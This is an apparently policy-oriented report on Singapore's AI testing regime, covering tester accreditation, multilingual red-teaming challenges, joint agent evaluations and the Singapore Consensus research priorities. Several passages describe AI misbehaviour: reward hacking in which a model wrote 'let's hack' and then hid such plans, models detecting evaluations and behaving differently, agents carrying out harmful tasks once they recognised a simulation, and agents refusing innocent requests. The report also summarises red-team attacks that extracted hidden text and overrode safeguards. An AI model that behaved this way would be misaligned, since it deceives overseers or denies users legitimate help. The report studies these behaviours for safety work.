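The four steps would probably have caught the gym fault if someone had thought of it beforehand and run enough tests. If the agent removes a stranger in one of every 200 attempts, fifty runs would miss the behaviour about 78 per cent of the time. The company decides how many runs to pay for and what failure rate to accept, although the person who loses her place is neither its customer nor its employee.

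### Accrediting the testers

A company that wants to hire outside testers has trouble telling a good firm from a bad one. If a firm reports no serious faults, the system may be sound, or the firm may have sent it only a few dozen easy prompts. The buyer hired a tester because it lacked the expertise to judge the system, so it usually can't judge the test either. Careful firms then have to compete on price with careless ones. The AI Verify Foundation argued that businesses struggle to identify capable firms because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI tester, and that technical testers are in short supply (Singapore Economic Development Board, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026).

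The Foundation's answer is the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which Teo announced on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out five areas of assessment:

- technical competence, which the Foundation checks by comparing the services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's January kit for language-model applications;
- good standing, including a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore;
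- financial sustainability;
- operational readiness and capacity;
- whether the firm's declared business matches what it can actually do.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal. The Foundation charges no fees and may introduce accredited firms to potential customers.

On 14 October IMDA named the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The Edge Singapore had listed all five, along with Advai and Ernst & Young, as showing early interest. At least four of the five had already tested applications in the Foundation's pilot or Sandbox, so the Foundation had some direct knowledge of their work, but it was also choosing among firms it already knew.

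Ng cautioned that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported. It covers specific testing competencies. One might be the kind of testing Knovel did for the property developer City Developments, which IMDA describes in the framework. Knovel tested whether the company's internal agent would reveal information to employees not authorised to see it. The test covered seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Knovel logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about the areas they could not access. For example, someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. A firm that can run this kind of test may not be able to measure racial bias in a hiring tool.

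The programme's terms also say that accreditation does not guarantee a system is safe, and that an assessment does not cover changes made afterwards. They exclude emergent risks, differences in deployment and "integration risks with third-party systems". The last exclusion is important for agents, because the gym incident arose from an agent's use of a third party's booking system. The published technical benchmark is the kit for language-model applications, not the agent kit that IMDA released on the day it named the first firms. A buyer with an agent to test should therefore ask whether a firm's accreditation covers agents.

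### Does accreditation solve the buyer's problem?

Accreditation should help buyers find competent testers. A buyer who knows nothing about red teaming can start from a list of firms that somebody has examined. Accreditation does less about the testers' incentives, because the company that deploys the system normally chooses and pays the tester. Most deployers presumably want to know about serious faults before their customers do. But a deployer that mainly wants a clean report to show its customers can look for a lenient firm, and a firm that hopes for repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

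The Foundation's five areas of assessment do not include independence from the client. The British version of accreditation would test impartiality as well as competence and consistency, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, a summary by the accountants' professional body ICAEW of options the UK government considered in 2025. Singapore's pilot required outside testers, and a similar rule for accredited work would be an easy improvement, though it would not change who pays for the testing.

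The Foundation charges no fees, which keeps the programme open to small firms and avoids one conflict of interest, since the Foundation does not depend on the firms it accredits for income. When the British government considered certifying assurance processes, it worried about cost and thought that standards for such a young market might become outdated. Singapore's yearly renewal is a reasonable response to that last risk.

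The programme's published terms do not provide for an outside body to review its accreditation decisions. The Foundation belongs to IMDA, which wrote the kit used as a benchmark and has a duty to grow the industry. The Foundation also supplies testing tools, introduces the firms to customers and wants more firms to apply. If it accredited a weak firm, it would therefore have reasons not to say so publicly.

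Other arrangements are possible. In the United Kingdom, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for the organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. National accreditation bodies usually submit to reviews by their foreign counterparts. In Singapore, Enterprise Singapore, the agency that supports local companies and oversees standards, already leads an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001. But that standard concerns management procedures, and accrediting technical testers requires different expertise. The Foundation probably has more of that expertise than anyone else in the country, which is a fair argument for letting it start the programme but not for leaving it unreviewed.

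Even a well-run programme needs customers, but no general law requires companies to have their AI systems tested, and testing can be expensive, judging by the pilot's labour costs. When a member of Parliament asked in August 2026 whether high-consequence uses of agents would face mandatory requirements, MDDI (2026) pointed to the voluntary framework and to an earlier reply about high-risk AI.

Singapore has been more demanding in cybersecurity. Licensed cybersecurity service providers must obtain a specified level of certification by 31 December 2026, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann (2026). These providers include penetration testers, who look for ways to break into computer systems and need a licence to do so, whereas a firm does not need one to test whether a bank's chatbot can be made to misbehave.

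Companies may still have reasons to pay for testing. The government has told Parliament that existing laws, including the Personal Data Protection Act, already cover many of AI's risks (MDDI, 2025). A bank whose agent leaks customers' data could face consequences under that law, and an independent test might help it avoid the leak. Large customers can also demand test results from their suppliers. Mayer Brown's mid-year review, *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026), noted a sharper emphasis on financial-sector oversight, so banks may be among the earlier buyers.

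These sources of demand are likely to favour companies that were already fairly careful. A firm that sells a cheap hiring agent to small businesses, and has no large customer asking questions, can skip the test. Teo has said that AI will in time need arrangements similar to those in civil aviation, which depends on "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations", according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Aircraft inspections are compulsory, however, while Singapore's AI testing is voluntary. Accreditation would become more important if Singapore made testing compulsory for some high-risk uses, because it would give the government a list of firms to do the work.

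### The proposed international standard

An international standard would give the accreditor a benchmark that IMDA hadn't written alone. On 20 April 2026, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore announced that Singapore had put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI through benchmarking and red teaming. It is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to their announcement, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The announcement coincided with a meeting in Singapore of the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). More than 35 national bodies were expected to attend.

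The project was by then almost a year old. Voting on the proposal (stage 10.60) closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a page from the German standards body, DIN, gives 12 September 2025 as the project's start date. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as an approved work item at stage 20.00, meaning the committee had registered it in its work programme. Publication is stage 60.60.

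The planned document is also a Technical Specification, not a full International Standard. ISO uses Technical Specifications when a subject is still developing or its members aren't ready to agree on a full standard. Singapore has therefore helped to start an international project on testing, but the standard that the announcement described does not yet exist.

The proposal, which the British standards body BSI reproduces in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, is fairly narrow. It covers systems that take text prompts and produce text. Its red teaming consists of attacks through prompts and excludes methods such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The drafters treat safety as part of quality, and plan to explain what testers should consider and how to interpret and document the results.

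They do not plan to set numerical requirements such as a minimum number of prompts, so two accredited firms could follow the specification and run tests of very different sizes. The specification would also be of little help to buyers of agents. In the gym case, it would at most cover the message telling the customer she had a place, not the cancellation that got it for her.

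## The AI Safety Institute and the evaluation of models

While accredited firms test finished products, the AI Safety Institute evaluates the underlying language models. It has found weaknesses, particularly in Asian languages, but mostly in models already available to the public. As described in press accounts, none of its agreements with the United Kingdom, Microsoft and Anthropic lets it test frontier models (the most capable ones) before release.

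### What the institute does

Testing and evaluation is the most visible of the institute's four areas. It focuses on how models behave across languages and cultures, and on how agents behave. Besides its larger exercises, the Singapore AISI lists three projects with one partner each: translating local safety benchmarks with Japan, studying with Canada whether AI judges are consistent across languages, and testing with Korea whether agents leak data.

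Work on the safe design, development and deployment of models is mostly university research. The Digital Trust Centre wants to prevent harmful output through better filters and "machine unlearning", which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. For content assurance, its researchers are looking for ways to distinguish human-made from machine-made content, watermark AI-generated media and trace harmful material to its creator. The centre lists six funded projects under the institute: three at Nanyang Technological University, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. Some, such as a project on verifiable computation, look more like the centre's 2022 work on digital trust than research designed for a safety institute.

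In its governance and policy work, the institute gives scientific advice to the government. It also studies AI's effects on society, including emotional dependency and "cognitive offloading", where people leave their thinking to a machine.

The institute's website does not list its staff numbers or a budget separate from the Digital Trust Centre's grant. The reports on two of the joint tests each seem to credit about a dozen people from Singapore. This is only a rough guide to the size of the testing team, because the names include IMDA officials with other duties.

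### The red-teaming challenges

In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited people from across Asia to look for cultural bias in language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine countries, and more than 300 people from seven countries took part online. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model from the national programme AI Singapore.

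Experts from each country first chose the three kinds of bias that mattered most there. They then wrote prompts in English and a regional language, posing as ordinary users with no harmful intent. Annotators marked the answers using a guide to what counted as harmful. In half a day, the experts collected 1,335 biased answers, and in 86 per cent of cases one prompt was enough to produce the answer. Gender bias was the largest category, at 26 per cent.

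Regional-language prompts produced 69.4 per cent of the biased answers, and English prompts produced the other 30.6 per cent. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it acknowledged that the experts' language skills had some influence. The figures are weaker evidence than they appear because they show each group's share of the successful prompts, not how often its prompts succeeded. If the experts wrote about 70 per cent of their prompts in regional languages, the models failed about equally often in English and in regional languages.

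The second challenge, in January 2026, tested for data leakage and did measure success rates. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) counts more than 80 experts from 14 countries, who worked in 12 regional languages as well as English. They had three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, first built in English and then localised. IMDA grouped the attempts by the weakness they exploited:

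| Weakness in the application | Success rate in English | Success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the intent behind a request | 48% | 59% |
| Mishandling unusual text | 22% | 53% |
| Yielding to social and cultural cues | 38% | 26% |
| Putting the user's instructions above its own | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concluded that most kinds of attack seemed to work better in regional languages than in English. The gap was large for unusual text, moderate for hidden intent and almost zero for conflicting instructions, while attacks using social and cultural cues worked better in English. The same experts attacked the same seven applications in English and in a regional language, so practice in one language could have helped them in the other. The two underlying models were Google's Gemma and a version of SEA-LION that AI Singapore built on Gemma, so the results may not hold for models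 from other developers.

The Vietnamese team finished the easy tasks within 30 minutes, but its approach didn't produce comparable results on applications in other languages, such as Malay. IMDA inferred that each language has its own weaknesses, which developers can't fix by improving the safeguards in English. An application could also refuse a request on one attempt and leak information when given the same request again, so a single refusal is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

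### Joint tests with other institutes

Singapore has helped lead all three joint tests that the international network of AI safety institutes has published. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) dates them to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The first was a pilot with the American and British institutes. The later two were larger and covered languages and agents.

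For the multilingual test, the institutes translated up to about 700 English prompts into each of nine languages, including French, Japanese, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Singapore used Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit, to run them on the open-weight models Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged the answers, and human annotators then marked them separately. To be acceptable, an answer had to be relevant and avoid enabling harm.

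*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they did worse in English. Their weakest results came from attempts to override safeguards, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

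The AI judge was a weak point, disagreeing with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Often a model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

The agent test used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. Some tasks in Singapore's part were openly harmful, while others were innocent but exposed the agent to malicious instructions or were easy to carry out carelessly. Annotators reviewed each agent's steps as well as its final answer. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports mean pass rates of about 46 per cent for a larger closed model and 23 per cent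 for a smaller open one.

An agent could fail a task by causing harm, but also by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools. About 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English ended in such execution failures. The pass rate therefore does not distinguish dangerous agents from incompetent ones, and it does not show that agents caused harm in most of the tasks. As agents become more capable, they should fail less often through incompetence, but some that now bungle a harmful task may learn to complete it.

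The numbers are also imprecise. With 156 tasks, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points either way for a pass rate near 46 per cent, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for the smaller model. The two AI judges disagreed with humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. In a few runs, an agent identified the setting as a simulation and carried out the harmful task anyway, and it might have behaved differently with a real person's money.

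In a smaller exercise, the Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart gave agents 12 realistic tasks from settings such as customer service. Agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled data while doing it.

### What English-language testing misses

Singapore has four official languages (English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil), and many residents mix them within a conversation. Its testers therefore have a practical reason to test models in languages other than English, and they have access to people who can judge the answers. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which introduces a safety dataset for Singapore's less-resourced languages, makes a similar case for the country as a testbed.

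Developers tend to tune their safeguards less thoroughly in languages other than English, so a model may understand a request in Malay well enough to answer it without recognising that it should refuse. If a bank's chatbot gave harmful answers in 1 per cent of English conversations and 5 per cent of Malay ones, and a fifth of the conversations were in Malay, then 10,000 conversations would produce 80 harmful answers in English and 100 in Malay. A tester who used only English would expect a total of 100 instead of 180.

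Translating an English test would catch some of these failures, but it would not add risks missing from the original. In the 2024 challenge, the Indian experts prioritized caste and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong et al., 2025), which built a safety benchmark around Southeast Asian cultures, found that models still struggled with culturally nuanced risks.

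A translated prompt can even fail to test what it was meant to test. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese in the joint exercise, received a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. But the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. Someone who knew Cantonese but not the Canadian copyright position would have missed this.

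Darshini Ramiah of IMDA told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that guardrails which appear robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages. The tests support her, although they do not show that models are consistently less safe outside English. Multilingual testing is still needed because models fail in different ways in different languages, so an English test cannot stand in for the rest. Singapore's own coverage still has a conspicuous gap, as neither challenge included Tamil, nor did the multilingual or agent tests.

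### Access to frontier models

Teo and the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum on AI safety on 6 November 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New Singapore-UK Agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance* (2024). Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* lists four areas of cooperation: safety research, international norms, exchanges of knowledge between the two institutes, and frameworks for testing. The list does not include access to models. The British institute has arrangements with developers to test models before release, but the reported terms do not extend these to Singapore.

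The June 2026 memorandum between IMDA and Microsoft covers research, information sharing and a policy framework for "trusted access" to frontier models, according to TechNode Global. The research includes work on agents, evaluation methods and benchmarks. Lee described the aim as exploring ways to get access, which does not mean that access has been granted.

Microsoft also provides indirect access to the most capable models. IMDA acknowledged that the company is not a leading frontier developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but pointed to Microsoft's own model and to the OpenAI and Anthropic models on its cloud platform. Testing models that customers can already use through a cloud service could still reveal faults, but it could not inform the original decision to release them.

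On 14 October 2026, MDDI signed a memorandum with Anthropic. Koh's *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (2026) reports that the company promised technical exchanges with the government to evaluate Anthropic's models for safety and security. The agreement also covers responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Organisations there can apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, as organisations elsewhere can.

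Memoranda of this kind usually record intentions and create no enforceable duties. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, for example, is by its own terms a statement of "shared understanding and intent" (Australian Government, 2026). Singapore's agreements are probably similar. The press accounts mention no penalty for withdrawing, no duty to hand over a model and no requirement that a developer wait for Singapore's results before releasing one.

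### An institute without a veto

An institute has a reason to be careful about criticising a developer's current model if the developer can withhold its next one. Even without an order to suppress a finding, staff might choose a milder test, leave out the company's name or report a serious failure as an area for further research. Adan and colleagues therefore define independence as requiring technical skill, freedom to choose methods and publish conclusions, the means to run and repeat tests, and lasting institutions.

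Singapore is well placed to run tests. In the joint exercises, it ran models on its own platform and designed the scoring instruments. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Singapore can download open-weight models and repeat a test without asking permission, but it needs developers' permission to test unreleased closed models. Its funding beyond 2027 is not yet secure.

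Even the British institute's access was fragile. The US government had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed the request in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* (2026). Washington has more influence over the companies, and Singapore has no comparable influence over American developers. The Business Times' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI deferred the model's public rollout while the US government sought early access to frontier models.

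The Singaporean state also has commercial ties to the companies. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic and led the company's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech use Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to Singapore under a separate agreement with MDDI, according to the ministry's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. A damaging finding about either company could therefore be awkward for other parts of the state as well as for the testers.

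None of this shows that the institute has softened a result, but its publications make it hard to hold a particular developer responsible. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the multilingual test but anonymise the scores, so a bank choosing between the models cannot tell which averaged 85 per cent and which 74. One innocent explanation is that the exercise was mainly about methods and several governments took part. But both models were open-weight, so fear of losing access was hardly a reason to anonymise the scores.

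The institute's defenders can point to benefits that don't depend on early access. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that other states can reuse the method of the 2024 challenge. They are not neutral, because they include people from IMDA and Humane Intelligence, which ran the challenge. IMDA reported that India was already looking at a similar exercise covering more of India's languages. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), an outside assessment, calls Singapore's attention to linguistic diversity a "bright spot".

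Developers also seem to see some value in the work. Google has agreed to develop multilingual safety benchmarks with IMDA and the industry group MLCommons, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*. A company that deploys a Thai or Khmer chatbot can act on the findings without waiting for the developer, for example by adding its own filters or keeping confidential data away from the model.

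This is a good defence of the institute's work on bias and data leakage, because faults found after release can still be fixed. It is much less persuasive for dangerous capabilities. If a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, attackers may be using it by the time Singapore's testers can examine it. IMDA made essentially this argument after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model, saying that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences.

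Singapore cannot compel a foreign developer to provide that access, but it could publish named results for the open-weight models it already tests, including the unflattering ones. Doing so would have little downside and would give outsiders some evidence of whether it is willing to report poor results.

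## The Singapore Consensus on research priorities

Singapore has little leverage over the companies that build frontier models, but it can bring their researchers together with academics and officials from rival countries. It has done so at the two International Scientific Exchanges on AI Safety, which produced the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Singapore Consensus. The agreement is real but fairly undemanding, because scientists who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that the question needs research.

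### The making of the 2025 report

A planning committee of eight experts wrote the first draft. Three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at the Mila institute in Montreal and one at Nanyang Technological University. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and on research agendas from companies, academics and government bodies.

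The committee sent the draft to all participants in advance. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised it in response to their comments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent people (Davies, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). The timing helped, since about 8,500 people were in Singapore for a large AI research conference (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*).

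The report came out 12 days after the meeting, which is quick for a document with more than 100 contributors. This was possible because the committee had started from a draft and existing research agendas. Tegmark and colleagues call the result a synthesis of "points of broad consensus", but their account of the process mentions no vote and no record of dissent. The organisers were also looking for agreement from the start. According to the website of the Singapore Conference on AI, the series that included the first Exchange, the report "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important research areas.

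### Assessment, development and control

The 2025 edition divides safety research into three areas on the principle of defence in depth, meaning that if one layer of protection fails, another may catch the problem.

**Risk assessment** covers how severe a potential harm would be and how likely it is. One research problem is how to run an "uplift study", which measures how much an AI system helps people do something harmful. Suppose 100 novices attempt a simulated cyberattack with a model's help and 100 attempt it without. If 30 succeed with the model and 20 without, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. But the margin of error for groups of this size is about 12 points, so the model may have made no difference. Larger studies cost more and take longer, and by the time the researchers finish, developers may have released a better model.

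Testers can also miss a capability altogether. Tegmark and colleagues cite a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release.

**Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result. A known difficulty is "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. In one documented case, a developer trained a model on programming problems and scored its work with automatic tests. The model wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them, which made the fault harder to see. Researchers still need a way to reward the behaviour they want.

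**Control** means monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong. One problem is how to spot malicious users without overwhelming staff with false alarms. If a chatbot service had a million conversations a day, 100 of them malicious, a monitor that caught 90 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If researchers could cut the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the flagged conversations would be malicious.

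### Why rivals might share safety research

Tegmark and colleagues also explain why competitors might cooperate on some of this work. Their term for it is an "area of mutual interest", and they credit the idea to a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI accidents and misuse can harm everyone, including companies and countries that had no part in them.
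2. Some safety research and information reduces this harm when more developers have it.
3. Sharing some of that research gives away little competitive advantage.
4. Competitors therefore have a reason to share it, even while they compete on capabilities.

The Singapore Consensus gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. A crash can make people nervous about flying in general, and knowing why a rival's aircraft crashed does little to help a manufacturer win that rival's orders. Max Tegmark told Davies that AI companies want to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce".

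The argument works well for some kinds of research. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann suggest that developers share the filters that remove child sexual abuse material and weapons protocols from training data. A filter is easy to share, and no developer benefits from training on that material. Incident reports and risk thresholds are other plausible candidates.

However, the 2025 report states the first premise too strongly. Tegmark and colleagues write that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur, but a developer may well gain customers when a competitor's model embarrasses its users. The premise is more convincing for incidents serious enough to turn the public or governments against the whole industry.

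Whether a developer gains from sharing information with a rival depends on the size of the incident it could prevent and on what the information gives away. Suppose a developer thinks that warning a rival about a flaw would reduce the chance of a serious incident by two percentage points. If the incident would cost the developer $500 million in lost business, the warning is worth $10 million to it. It should share the information if doing so costs it $1 million in competitive advantage, but not if it would help the rival close a gap worth $50 million. The argument better explains why a developer would share results it already has than why it would pay for the research, since each developer would prefer that another paid.

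Aircraft manufacturers share safety information partly out of enlightened self-interest, but also because governments investigate serious air accidents and certify aircraft before airlines can fly them. AI lacks equivalent government oversight.

Singapore's position differs from that of the developers. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) said that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but has to care about how they build aircraft because it runs a busy air hub. A country in that position gives up very little when it asks manufacturers to share safety information. Its enthusiasm for sharing is therefore poor evidence that American and Chinese developers have the same incentives.

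The 2026 edition defines mutual interest more cautiously. In 2025 the term meant research that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". Casper and Mindermann apply it to research with "minimal downside risks" for those who collaborate, with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The new definition is easier to defend but gives developers less reason to act, because research can be low-risk to share without benefiting the developer that shares it.

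### A test that reveals too much

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are a hard case for this argument. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help an amateur do something very dangerous, but only when its testers use an unusual method to draw the ability out. Other developers need to know because their models may have the same ability. But the method could also help a criminal, or show a rival how to get more out of its own model.

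Tegmark and colleagues write that a company or country may want to warn others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, so that they can prepare. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, they write, "could be sensitive to share".

Leaving the method out of a warning is sensible, but it makes the warning hard to check. Another developer might run its usual tests, find nothing and conclude that the warning was mistaken. If the warning came from a rival country, the developer might suspect an attempt to slow it down. Adding detail would make the warning more credible but also more dangerous.

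One partial solution is the "double-blind" evaluation infrastructure that both editions recommend, which keeps the model's parameters from the evaluator and the exact tests from the developer. An outside body could use it to try the sensitive method on several companies' models and tell each company only whether its own model had the dangerous ability. The companies would have to trust that body with access to their models, and the developer that found the method would have to trust it with the method. Casper and Mindermann report that this infrastructure is possible but that developers have been slow to adopt it.

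The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition leaves out the caution about elicitation methods. It describes better evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest that may become critical within months. The new exception for intellectual property doesn't replace the caution, because a dangerous method isn't necessarily a trade secret.

### What changed in 2026

The second Exchange had more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and the report took about two months to finish. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* attributes the update to more capable models, the expected spread of agents, and growing misuse for scams, cyberattacks and sexual content.

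The most visible change is a fourth research area, societal resilience, which in 2025 was a single paragraph at the end of the section on control. Casper and Mindermann made it a separate area because the year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience research covers how society can limit the damage when safeguards fail. Researchers might study how to patch vulnerable software quickly across hospitals and power companies, or how to set up a shared system for reporting AI incidents.

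The 2026 edition also gives priority to three problems that had become more urgent.

**Misuse.** Casper and Mindermann cite figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, showing that the number of realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large usually means the starting number was small, but the number is clearly rising. They also report that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. This helps defenders if they can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

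Anyone can download open-weight models, modify them and run them without supervision. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If a developer withholds a dangerous capability today, a downloadable model may therefore have it within a year. External safeguards such as content filters don't help much, because users can switch them off. Filtering the training data looks more promising. In one experiment that Casper and Mindermann cite, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to later retraining on the subject as standard methods did. Researchers don't yet know which other capabilities this would work for.

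**Systems that resist oversight.** Some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. When the evaluator Apollo Research tested one of Anthropic's models, the model's outputs often mentioned the test, and Apollo concluded that its results couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Singapore and its partners encountered a milder version of this problem in their joint test of agents. Developers have also begun using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so researchers need a way to check the supervising systems.

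The main report of 2026 dropped some of the more theoretical topics in the 2025 edition, including a section on metrology, the science of measurement, and a passage on corrigibility, which means designing a system so that it lets an authorised person correct it or shut it down. The new edition discusses loss of control in stronger terms than the old one, so these cuts don't seem to be a retreat from worries about advanced AI in favour of the practical testing that IMDA prefers. Casper and Mindermann write of "credible fears" that some AI systems could soon spread through the internet like an invasive species. The writers seem to have favoured problems that researchers can already observe, including some of the most alarming ones.

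### Ten principles for agents

The 2026 edition also includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The report compares government guidance with published accounts of developers' practices and identifies ten principles. The right-hand column below applies each principle to a hypothetical agent that pays a company's invoices.

| Principle | What it requires | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
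| Least privilege | Only the access needed for the current task | Can prepare payments but can't edit suppliers' bank details |
| Traceable identity | A verifiable link between the agent and whoever authorised it | Identifies itself to the bank as acting for the finance department |
| Auditability | Records from which others can reconstruct its actions | Keeps a log that nobody can alter unnoticed |
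| Validated deployment | Tests and release conditions that suit its autonomy and setting | Starts with small payments to known suppliers |
| Adversarial resilience | Ability to withstand deliberate attacks | Ignores instructions hidden in an invoice |
| Multi-agent stability | Safeguards against errors spreading between agents | Doesn't pay twice because a purchasing agent repeated an order |
| Runtime assurance | Detection of unusual behaviour during operation | Loses access if payments suddenly multiply |
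| Interruptibility | A way to stop it that it can't disable | The finance director can halt it from a separate system |
| Legibility | Reasoning that people can follow | Shows which order it matched to each invoice |
| Human oversight | Review of high-stakes or irreversible actions | A manager approves large payments |

The principles overlap on purpose. If a fraudster fools the agent with a false invoice, the agent's limited access may keep it from changing the bank details, and the manager may still notice the payment.

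Least privilege is the principle that governments agree on most. Singapore's framework for agents recommends it, as do China's industry ministry and a Chinese industry alliance. The US standards agency, NIST, has worked on similar controls. Logging and agent identity also have fairly broad support. The principles for groups of interacting agents are much less developed, partly because companies may be reluctant to let others test their proprietary agents together.

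Casper and Mindermann fairly call the findings exploratory. The companion report shows that many organisations recommend similar practices, but they may have borrowed from one another, and a developer's description of its own safeguards doesn't prove that they work. Singapore's influence is also visible, as IMDA's framework is among the sources for several principles and IMDA supplied much of the secretariat.

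The companion report spreads responsibility more widely than Singapore's own framework, which places most of it on the companies that deploy agents. For least privilege, it recommends that agent developers build in checks on tool use, deployers set the limits, and cloud platforms provide isolated environments. This is an improvement because a company that rents an invoice agent can't rebuild it to add a missing control.

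### Who took part

The 2025 edition lists 113 people and the 2026 edition 120, including committee members and writers. The table groups them by the organisation shown beside their names. The country totals are approximate because some organisations work in several countries. The table counts Google DeepMind as American because its owner is American.

| Affiliation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American organisations | 44 | 34 |
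| Singaporean organisations | 21 | 33 |
| Chinese organisations | 15 | 22 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | 11 | 6 |
| Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei | 0 | 4 |
| Foreign AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office | 9 | 5 |
| US federal bodies | 0 | 0 |

Outside Singapore, China's role grew the most. In 2025 its contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. Its large technology companies joined in 2026, along with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee came from Chinese organisations, compared with two of the eight on the 2025 planning committee. DeepSeek, an obvious candidate because of its open-weight models, appears on neither list.

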